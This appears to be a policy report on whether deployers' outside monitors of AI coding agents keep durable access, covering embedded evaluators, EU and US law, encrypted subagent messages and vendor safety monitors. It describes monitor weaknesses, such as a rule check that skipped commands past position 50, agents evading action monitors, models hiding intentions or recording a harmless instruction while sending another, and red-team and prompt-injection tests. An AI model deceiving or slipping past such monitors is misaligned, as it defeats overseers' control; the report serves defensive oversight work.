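Oversight that fails one test can still be useful. For example, companies pay the accountants who audit their books, but UK law gives those auditors a right to see the books at any time. A right like that can partly make up for the auditor's financial interest in keeping the client.

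### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators such as METR. He wanted them to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The following month, six METR staff started work at Anthropic's offices. They use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

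Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, evaluators can examine the evidence privately and publish their conclusions. This is a sensible way to handle real secrets, provided evaluators are free to publish conclusions the company dislikes.

METR does best on financial independence. It says it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies it studies. Losing that would be inconvenient, but METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months in 2026, so it could probably afford to pay for much of the access it needs.

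Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. In METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and describe the kinds of missing evidence.

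Readers of that report can therefore tell how much they have to take on trust. But they can't check the reasoning, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Anthropic also controls the sources of the evidence, since METR's staff use Anthropic's tools and records. Employee-like access reduces this problem because six people working inside a company can compare several sources, and hiding something from all of them is harder than leaving a field out of a data feed. But six people can examine only a small part of what Anthropic does.

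Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

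The point about revocable authority is right, and Amodei's comparison with banks fails there because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas METR is at Anthropic by Anthropic's invitation. METR had even weaker protection in an earlier project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. AI companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, but any company could have left partway through without METR telling the public.

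The social ties are also a weakness, but they would be difficult to avoid. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked together. Rules as strict as those in accounting might exclude most of the qualified evaluators.

METR's record is also evidence against the claim that it can't be a meaningful check. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which one of its staff attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises show that invited evaluators can find and publish serious faults. Because both companies had agreed to the tests, it remains unclear what would happen if METR wanted to investigate something they preferred to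 keep closed.

Those exercises may help deployers indirectly if vendors use what they learn to improve the monitoring they sell. But METR's access is to Anthropic's own models and systems. If a bank's hook stopped reporting some of Claude Code's actions, that access wouldn't recover the missing events for the bank.

### Accenture as a paid evaluator

Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, which will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture also uses Claude Code more than any other Anthropic customer.

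By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's money to survive, since $1 billion over five years would be about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion a year. Its operational dependence is more worrying, because many of its staff use Anthropic's product. Bad publicity for Claude could also embarrass Accenture with its clients.

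One advantage of Accenture being a large customer is that it has a direct interest in Claude Code working safely. Anthropic was also open about the funding problem, saying that the money should come from a pool or from government but that neither existed yet.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access and money. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

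### OpenAI's assessors and Apollo's two roles

OpenAI says it has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It went further in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

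OpenAI therefore chose the assessors, had to agree to what each one studies, and can edit part of what they publish. The scope may matter more than the redactions, because readers can see where text is blacked out but can't see that an assessor was never allowed to examine a particular system. Delays also matter because AI companies release new models so often that a late report may describe one that few customers still use.

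Apollo's position is unusual because it also sells Watcher, which monitors OpenAI's Codex. In an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 9 July 2026, Apollo looked for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, it compared Sol with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions of Sol. Five days after the assessment, a Codex release moved Sol to the multi-agent system whose messages OpenAI had encrypted since June, and Watcher could no longer read the instructions Sol gave its subagents.

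Apollo's two roles could distort its judgement in opposite directions. It needs OpenAI's cooperation to keep Watcher working well with Codex, so it might soften a critical assessment. It also sells protection against misbehaving agents, so it might overstate the danger they pose.

Apollo Research's public explanation for doing both, given on its product page, is that Watcher brings its monitoring research into production. That is a good reason for researchers to build a product, but it doesn't address what Apollo would do if a critical finding threatened its relationship with OpenAI.

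Apollo's documentation tells customers plainly that Watcher can't read messages Codex encrypts, which is some evidence that Apollo doesn't hide OpenAI's faults. But that disclosure also protects Apollo, because customers would otherwise blame Watcher for the gap. A better test would be whether a severe finding about a model, made just before OpenAI released it, appeared in full. Apollo could reduce the concern by disclosing its commercial interest in each assessment and having different staff handle the two kinds of work.

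### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

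The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to hire an external auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline. The six companies may meet it anyway, since they all have reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. But they will hire the auditors themselves, and because they signed voluntarily, any of them can stop taking part.

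It is less clear what the auditors will be able to see. When Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture in September, nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators may access or must report. If the January standards cover only companies' internal controls, a company could keep its promise whether it gave its auditor wide access or little more than paperwork to check.

### The EU AI Act's logging rules

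The EU AI Act is the main law that could require a coding agent's vendor to record what the agent does. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The vendor must explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and the vendor and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. People overseeing the system must also be able to interrupt it.

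These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Even then, the rules won't cover most coding agents. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, and the listed purposes include choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit and running critical infrastructure, but not writing software. If a bank uses Codex to write a credit-scoring program, the program may be high-risk, but that doesn't by itself make Codex high-risk.

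A deployer could bring an agent within the rules by giving it a high-risk task. If a company adapted a coding agent to rank job applicants, for example, it would take on the provider's legal duties under Article 25, including the logging duty. The original vendor would have to cooperate and give the company "reasonably expected technical access".

This duty to help is the closest the Act comes to providing what a deployer's monitor needs, but a vendor can easily avoid it by clearly saying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The access is also meant to help the company comply with the Act, which might require good logs but not a hook that lets an outside monitor block each command. Article 12 requires only a record of events.

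### The Commission's powers over AI models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those inside Claude Code and Codex. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a company and, if they aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models.

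The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No voluntary arrangement gives an overseer this much independence. The Commission chooses the experts, and the company can't end the evaluation or edit its conclusions, although the Commission must protect trade secrets in what it publishes. The experts' access is again the weak point, because the company would build or operate much of it. The Commission's power to demand source code helps, since experts could use the code to check whether an API behaves as the company says.

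None of this gives deployers rights. A bank can complain about a vendor, but it can't make the Commission open an evaluation. An evaluation of a model may also reveal little about the harness, which determines what an outside monitor receives.

The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models gives outside evaluators a larger role. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories whose models may pose systemic risks agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a company that has searched properly but can't find a suitable evaluator.

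The second exception is reasonable while there are so few qualified evaluators, but it could become an excuse if companies set the requirements too high. A company can also leave the code and try to show compliance in another way. Like the Commission's powers, the code is about testing models for severe risks. It doesn't cover whether a deployer can attach its own monitor to an agent.

### California and New York

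California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. When these developers release a new model, they must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. They don't have to use outside evaluators, so a company could comply by reporting that none took part.

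Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. One such incident, similar to the monitor evasion that Transluce measured, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. However, the law refers to the developer's own monitoring. If Codex deceived a bank's monitor to force-push over the main branch, OpenAI would probably have nothing to report, because losing some code is far from catastrophic.

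New York's similar RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Deployers could learn about dangerous models from these reports, but neither state's law gives deployers, or the makers of their monitors, access to anything inside an agent.

No agreement or AI law described here guarantees that a deployer's monitor will have an interface. The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't either, since it gives access to researchers who study risks to society.

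| Arrangement | Who gets access | To what | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployer's own monitor, such as Watcher | The deployer and the monitor's maker | Hooks, transcripts and gateway traffic | The vendor or the deployer |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Anthropic's internal tools and information | Anthropic or METR |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | OpenAI or the assessor, subject to their agreement |
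| White House accord | Auditors the companies hire | Not yet clear | The companies |
| EU AI Act, logging | Vendors and deployers of high-risk systems, and regulators on request | Event logs, from December 2027 | EU lawmakers |
| EU AI Act, model evaluations | The Commission and experts it appoints | General-purpose models, including source code | The Commission, or a court |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators | Models that may pose systemic risks | The company, by leaving the code |
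| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State officials and the public | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports to the state | State lawmakers, or Congress by overriding them |

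## Does the record carry over to coding agents?

A deployer that relies on an outside monitor has to judge whether its vendors will keep supplying what the monitor needs, since no law makes them do so. The experience of researchers, security firms, mechanics and budgeting apps supports a pessimistic argument with four premises:

1. An outside monitor needs something that only the agent's vendor can supply.
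2. Companies reduce outsiders' access when it costs them more than it brings in.
3. AI vendors face the same incentives as those companies.
4. Access lasts longer when a law requires it than when it depends on goodwill.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that vendors will probably cut back what monitors receive at some point, even though they have mostly expanded it so far. Premise 4 implies that a legal duty would protect deployers better than a vendor's promise. All four premises face serious objections, and the claim about AI vendors' incentives is the most doubtful because deployers are paying customers.

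### What only the vendor can supply

Deployers can depend less on the vendor in two ways. They can use security software to record an agent's commands through the operating system, or they can use an open-source harness, which lets them change the code that runs the agent. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 7% used one such harness, OpenCode, at work.

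The operating system can't show why an agent ran a command. Even OpenAI, which knows Codex better than any customer does, needs the agent's logs for that. When security software on an employee's computer reports that Codex did something unusual, OpenAI has an AI system look for the reason in the Codex logs and pass its analysis to human staff.

An open-source harness helps more. The code for Codex's command-line program, its developer kit and the server behind its apps is public. If OpenAI deleted a hook event, a deployer could restore it in its own copy. But a deployer couldn't recover the text of encrypted messages between Codex's agents because, as *Codex Is Still Open Source* explains, the public code has no way to decrypt them.

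OpenCode has the same limit whenever it uses a model on a vendor's servers. A deployer could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, but it would have to give up the models inside Claude Code and Codex. So a narrower version of the premise is true. Without the vendor's help, a deployer can find out much of what an agent did but often can't find out why.

### The interfaces nobody remembers

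The known cases of lost access aren't a random sample. Journalists covered the end of Twitter's free API because many people lost something they used. Few would write about an interface that kept working for another year. A deployer therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often companies withdraw access.

The claim about costs can also become circular, because someone can always say that an interface a company keeps open must have been worth the cost. Testing the claim requires separate evidence of what the access cost the company, which some of the cases provide. Twitter urgently needed revenue, and Reddit's posts had become valuable as training data. CrowdTangle fits the claim less well, since Meta kept it running for about three years after disbanding the team that supported it. High costs seem to make withdrawal more likely without determining when it happens.

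Even a low rate of withdrawal would be a problem for a deployer that needs monitoring for many years. Suppose each vendor had a 5% chance per year of removing something the monitor needs. The chance that a given vendor would do so at least once in ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For a deployer that monitors agents from three vendors, the chance of at least one removal would be about 79% if the vendors acted independently. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the interfaces that stayed open.

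### Customers who can leave

Academic researchers did not pay Twitter for access, so Twitter lost no revenue from them when it cut them off. A bank that uses Codex pays OpenAI and could move to Claude Code. This is the best reason to expect vendors to treat deployers better than platforms treated researchers.

Developers do change agents quickly. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found large shifts within months:

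| Agent | Share of developers using it at work, earlier | Share in May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| Codex | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year earlier) | 21% |
| Cursor | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |

Developers can use several agents, so many of Claude Code's new users may have kept their old agent. But Orosz (2026) wrote in *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* that almost every tech company seemed to be changing its tools. Eighteen months earlier, the usual choice had been to buy GitHub Copilot and use ChatGPT.

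Vendors compete hard for these customers. In June 2026 OpenAI offered companies two free months of Codex and a one-click tool for switching from a rival, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026). Anthropic responded within hours by raising Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% for about a month.

The market may be less open than this suggests. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* attributes 83% of identifiable agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code. That figure is rough because Amplifying counts Codex's work in pull requests, which can each bundle many changes, but counts some other agents' work in smaller units. It also leaves out companies' private code. Still, a vendor with a large lead has less reason to worry about losing a few customers over a missing log field.

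The ability to switch vendors protects outside monitoring only if deployers would leave a vendor over it, and there is little direct evidence that they would. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey in which 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval. These users want control, but a vendor's own permission prompts can provide it.

What vendors choose to sell is better evidence of demand. OpenAI promotes Codex's exported logs and administrator controls to security teams, and it would have little reason to build them if large customers didn't care. Anthropic evidently thinks that safety helps sell coding agents too. It paid the testing firm Trajectory Labs to compare how well the two companies' agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and published the results. In auto mode, three recent Claude models each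 resisted all 720 attempts, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the gap may have changed.

Customers are less likely to defend access they don't use. In Stack Overflow's survey, 68% preferred a single agent to a complex setup with several. Such users lost little when OpenAI encrypted the messages between Codex's agents, which may help explain why the change has lasted. Deployers who do care can switch only if another vendor offers better access. If OpenAI withholds text to prevent distillation, its rivals have the same motive to do so.

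### When OpenAI dropped Cursor

Paying for access doesn't guarantee it. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said that Musk's companies had violated contracts before and that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. OpenAI proposed a cutoff of 12 November, which it described as the maximum notice under the contract.

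Cursor was OpenAI's competitor as well as its customer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that by the time of the announcement, Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a model built with its new owner. A bank that only uses a coding agent is much safer, but the maker of an outside monitor could be in a position like Cursor's, especially if a rival AI company bought it.

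The contract gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, half what Meta gave CrowdTangle's users. Having other suppliers probably helped Cursor more. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models carried only 5% of its AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*). Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss. Still, a deployer that uses several agents would be similarly protected if one vendor cut off access.

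### Competition from the vendors' own monitors

Outside monitors may also lose customers because the vendors' own monitors are good enough. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic also stopped charging users on those plans for the extra text that auto mode's checking model processes. Watcher, by comparison, adds a few per cent to the cost of running an agent.

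Auto mode is much better at blocking dangerous commands than a person who has stopped reading the permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

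The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, and a person who approves almost all of them can easily miss an unsafe one.

A deployer deciding whether to add an outside monitor needs to know what auto mode misses, which a comparison with tired humans doesn't show. The pilot that Apollo Research ran with Anthropic is more useful. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and auto mode at first missed 12% of them. After Anthropic used Apollo's findings to improve auto mode, the miss rate fell to 7%. Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never received, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

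Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that the miss rate may differ in ordinary work. The pilot still shows that an outside company could find weaknesses that remained after Anthropic's own testing. Apollo was also in the odd position of improving a free competitor to Watcher.

OpenAI's Auto-review has a narrower scope, checking only requests to leave Codex's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

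That saves developers hundreds of interruptions. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and shouldn't be treated as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend also using other kinds of monitoring, which leaves room for outside products.

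Vendors' own controls can also fail without customers noticing. *When the Guardrails Slip* (Apostolopoulos, 2026) describes a fault in how Claude Code applied customers' rules against certain commands. Checking very long chains of commands had frozen the interface, so engineers limited the check to the first 50. If an agent put a banned forced push at position 51, Claude Code would ask the user instead of refusing it automatically. Apostolopoulos writes that asking could amount to giving permission in an automated session.

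A hook would have received the whole chain and could have blocked it. Apostolopoulos works for a company that sells a hook-based monitor, but the example is good. The engineers had an ordinary reason for the limit, and customers had no easy way to know that it had weakened their rules.

Deployers can use both kinds of monitor. Anthropic says a company's rules that forbid an action or require asking the user still apply before auto mode's own check. When auto mode launched, that check also blocked forced pushes by default, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*. There is little sign that either vendor has weakened its hooks to favour its own monitor.

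But vendors probably added hooks partly because large customers wanted to control what agents did. If most of those customers become satisfied with the vendor's built-in monitor, fewer will complain when an outside monitor loses access to information. Antivirus firms had a similar problem when Microsoft promoted its own security product while stopping them from modifying the Windows kernel. AI vendors therefore have more incentive to provide access than social media platforms had, but mainly the access that many paying customers use.

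### Whether legal duties last

Companies can keep an interface open voluntarily for a long time. Twitter's free API lasted more than sixteen years without a legal duty, longer than the UK's open banking interfaces have existed, which is almost nine years. The legal duty matters more once a company wants to stop. Twitter could end free access when it chose, but a British bank that shut its interface would break a regulator's order.

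Legal access has often been slow to arrive, both for researchers seeking platforms' non-public data and for Americans seeking their bank data. A similar law for coding agents might take effect after vendors had replaced the products it was written for. Google has already replaced Gemini CLI.

This is a strong objection to relying on a new law for the next few years. It is a weaker objection to the claim that access lasts once a law has made it work. The American car diagnostic port and the police wiretap system have each lasted about thirty years, but government officials rely on both, and no similarly powerful group relies on a bank's monitor. People may also remember successful laws more readily than failed ones, which would bias the comparison between law and goodwill in favor of law.

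A rigid duty to give notice could also delay security fixes. If Anthropic had been held to the three months' notice that EU banks must normally give, customers would have waited longer for it to stop hooks from rewriting users' answers in some cloud sessions. The banking rule makes an exception for emergencies, but a vendor might struggle to show that a sensible precaution was an emergency.

Some legal duties leave a vendor free to change its interface. Microsoft, for example, could still redesign Windows security under its parity rule. The risk to security fixes is therefore a good objection to a badly designed rule, but a much weaker one to legal duties in general. Delay is harder to avoid, because even a well-designed rule takes time to pass and enforce.

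### Reasoning that models don't write down

An access rule can only give a monitor information that exists. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this text may learn why an agent is about to act, or catch it planning to get round a rule.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that newer models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing down their reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

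General progress in AI seems to be part of the cause. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, they also get better at reasoning without written steps. The researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. Vendors are unlikely to give up that progress to make monitoring easier.

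The change may affect vendors' own monitors before outside ones. Codex already gives its users only a short summary of the model's reasoning, so an outside monitor would lose less information. A parity rule could entitle a deployer to everything OpenAI's monitor reads, but if the model solves a problem without writing anything down, neither monitor will have any reasoning to read.

Monitors will then have to rely more on what agents do, but monitoring actions is getting harder too. In AISI's simulated tests, when a monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones had. AISI still considers monitoring useful. As written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will rely more on the other text around an action, including the developer's request and the instructions one agent gives another.

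## Ways to make monitoring access last

Access is durable if it continues, with its useful content, after the vendor would prefer to end it. Three tests follow from this definition:

- The access survives a change in the vendor's interests. Twitter's free API failed this test when the company needed money.
- The access keeps its useful content. Codex still records each message between its agents, but a monitor now receives ciphertext.
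- The access covers new products. The American diagnostic port still works, but carmakers have moved much of the useful data to wireless systems.

### Notice before removal

A vendor can number the versions of an interface, announce when it will retire one and keep that version working until then. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data, adopted a policy like this in 2026. Anthropic created MCP and contributed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

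The Model Context Protocol (MCP) policy requires at least twelve months between the release that marks a feature as deprecated and the feature's removal. Anyone who proposes a removal must explain how users can switch, or state that they don't need to. If a serious security flaw has no other fix, the maintainers can shorten the period to 90 days. The main software kits for MCP must also mark the feature as deprecated in their own code, so programmers who don't read the announcements may still notice.

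MCP had needed such a rule. In 2025 it gained message batching, which the maintainers removed less than three months later with no deprecation period. But maintaining old features takes a lot of work. At a meeting in March 2026, companies with large MCP systems described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt".

This policy covers the protocol but not the hooks inside a harness, for which deployers have looser promises. OpenAI moved Codex's hooks from experimental to stable on 23 April 2026, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (2026). OpenAI's *Feature Maturity* says that the behaviour and configuration of stable features "remain consistent over time". Transcripts have less protection. docs.rs' *Module transcript*, which documents a third-party program that reads Claude Code's transcripts, warns that their format isn't formally documented and changes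 between releases. The program skips any line it can't interpret, so a monitor built the same way could lose evidence after an update.

If MCP's notice rule had applied to the messages between Codex's agents, OpenAI might have had to keep them readable until at least June 2027. But such a rule would need to cover a field's contents as well as its existence, because OpenAI kept the `content` field and left it blank.

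Advance notice gives a deployer time to prepare for losing an interface but doesn't prevent the loss, and it doesn't help with a new product that never had the interface. Maintainers can also make exceptions. The July 2026 revision of MCP, which introduced the deprecation policy, removed the protocol's sessions without deprecating them first, according to Zuplo's *Versions and governance*.

### Contracts with large buyers

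A bank that spends millions of dollars a year on a coding agent could ask for more than notice. A clause in its contract might read:

> The vendor will send the customer's monitor every action an agent proposes, and every instruction one agent gives another, in readable form. The agent will wait for the monitor's decision before acting. These terms apply to every agent product the customer uses during this agreement. If the vendor stops meeting them, the customer may end the agreement without penalty and receive a refund.

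Vendors already sell some access to records through contracts. OpenAI's Enterprise plan for Codex, for example, gives customers audit logs and control over how long OpenAI keeps data, but neither lets customers block anything an agent does. Large customers may have negotiated stronger terms, but such contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how common they are or how well they work.

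Buyers would have more influence if they asked for the same clause together, and some already meet. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase and American Express joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP and had 146 members by then (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Members joined to work on shared standards, though, and there is no public sign that they have discussed contract terms.

A small company usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. It may still benefit, because a vendor that builds a hook for a large bank will probably offer the same software to everyone. But only the bank could demand a refund if the vendor removed the hook.

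Even the bank is protected only until its contract ends. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice their contract allowed, which was about eleven weeks. A vendor whose interests have changed could wait for renewal and then refuse the clause or charge much more for it. The right to leave also doesn't help the bank much if every rival withholds the same information.

### A readable copy for the deployer

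Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, filed the June 2026 bug report about Codex's encrypted messages. He proposed that OpenAI keep the encryption but give the deployer a readable copy, as Vaughan's *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* explains.

When the main agent gives a subagent a task, its model would fill in two fields. Codex would send the encrypted one to the subagent, as it does now, and keep the readable one, called `task_message`, in the local history. It would reject any call that left the readable field blank. Each communication would be limited to 8 KiB, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, to control storage costs.

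Remizov also published a modified version of Codex that works this way. It lets the deployer choose encrypted messages alone, encrypted messages with a readable copy, or ordinary text.

Vaughan gives an example of what the copy would add. A developer asks Codex to make a program's login system use JWTs (signed tokens that prove who a user is) and to update all the tests. The main agent assigns the login code to one subagent and the two sets of tests to two others. One of the test subagents breaks the tests. If it was told to "update tests to use JWT", the subagent probably made the mistake, but if the main agent told it to "rewrite the test suite", the instruction was too broad.

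| Who | Before June 2026 | Since the change | Under Remizov's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer and an outside monitor | The full instruction | The task's name and sender, but not the instruction | The readable copy |
| OpenAI's servers | The full instruction | The full instruction | The full instruction |
| The subagent's model | The full instruction | The full instruction, after OpenAI decrypts it | The full instruction, after OpenAI decrypts it |
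| A rival AI company posing as a customer | The full instruction | The task's name and sender, but not the instruction | The readable copy |

With the copy, the developer could quickly find out which agent to correct. A monitor could also compare the instruction with the developer's request while the subagent was still working.

The proposal has the main agent's model write both fields, but Vaughan doesn't discuss the risk that they won't match or describe any check for it. The model might carelessly shorten the readable copy, or deceptively record a harmless instruction while sending a different one. OpenAI could prevent this by having its servers copy the instruction just before encrypting it, which would also avoid paying for the model to write everything twice.

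The last row of the table gives the most likely reason for OpenAI to refuse, since it probably encrypted the messages to stop rivals from training models on them. Instead of refusing, it could offer copies only to companies whose identity it has checked and whose contracts forbid training models on them. A determined rival might still get some copies through another company's account. But letting a bank read its own agents' instructions seems to add little risk, because rivals can already collect much of a session.

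Vaughan suggests that OpenAI's motive was instead to stop attackers from tricking a subagent into revealing its instructions. If so, OpenAI would have less reason to object to Remizov's copy. Encryption does little to prevent that trick, because the subagent's model still receives the instructions as ordinary text.

OpenAI had not adopted the proposal by December 2026. A deployer can run Remizov's version, but must then merge OpenAI's updates into it. It takes less work to tell the main agent, in the project's standing instructions, to write each task to a file before delegating it. Vaughan warns that the model may not always comply.

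If OpenAI adopted the proposal, it could later stop producing new copies, though the deployer would keep those already on its machines. The proposal also covers only three kinds of message in one product, so a new agent, or a new way for agents to communicate, would need the same fix again.

### Open standards and conformance tests

Connecting five monitors to each of four coding agents takes twenty separate connections. A common standard would reduce that to nine, one for each monitor and each agent. A deployer could then change vendors without rebuilding its monitoring, which would make its threat to leave more believable.

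A conformance test checks whether a product follows the standard. For a blocking hook, a tester might ask an agent to force-push, have the monitor refuse, and then check that the branch hasn't changed. The tester could repeat the request with the monitor switched off to see whether the hook still blocks the push. A good test would also have one agent give another a known instruction and check that the monitor received the words, a check that Codex's larger models would currently fail.

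The best-known standards efforts don't yet provide such a hook. OpenTelemetry, whose format Claude Code and Codex use for exported logs, is developing shared names for what AI agents do. These names describe records of operations, called "spans", so they can help a monitor read what happened but can't make an agent wait. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* marks them as still in development. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project gave its AI conventions their own repository in June 2026 but had made no official release from it by 21 August.

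The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agents in early 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST also asked for comments on how to secure agents and held listening sessions about barriers to adopting AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. None of these early plans defined a blocking hook.

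One of the Agentic AI Foundation's working groups covers tracing, audits and forensics, according to the foundation's *AGNTCon + MCPCon North America* page. Another group, led by staff from Bloomberg and Saxo Bank, is designing "interceptors" for MCP. One type, a validator, inspects an operation and returns a pass or a fail. An early Go implementation includes an example that blocks dangerous tool calls.

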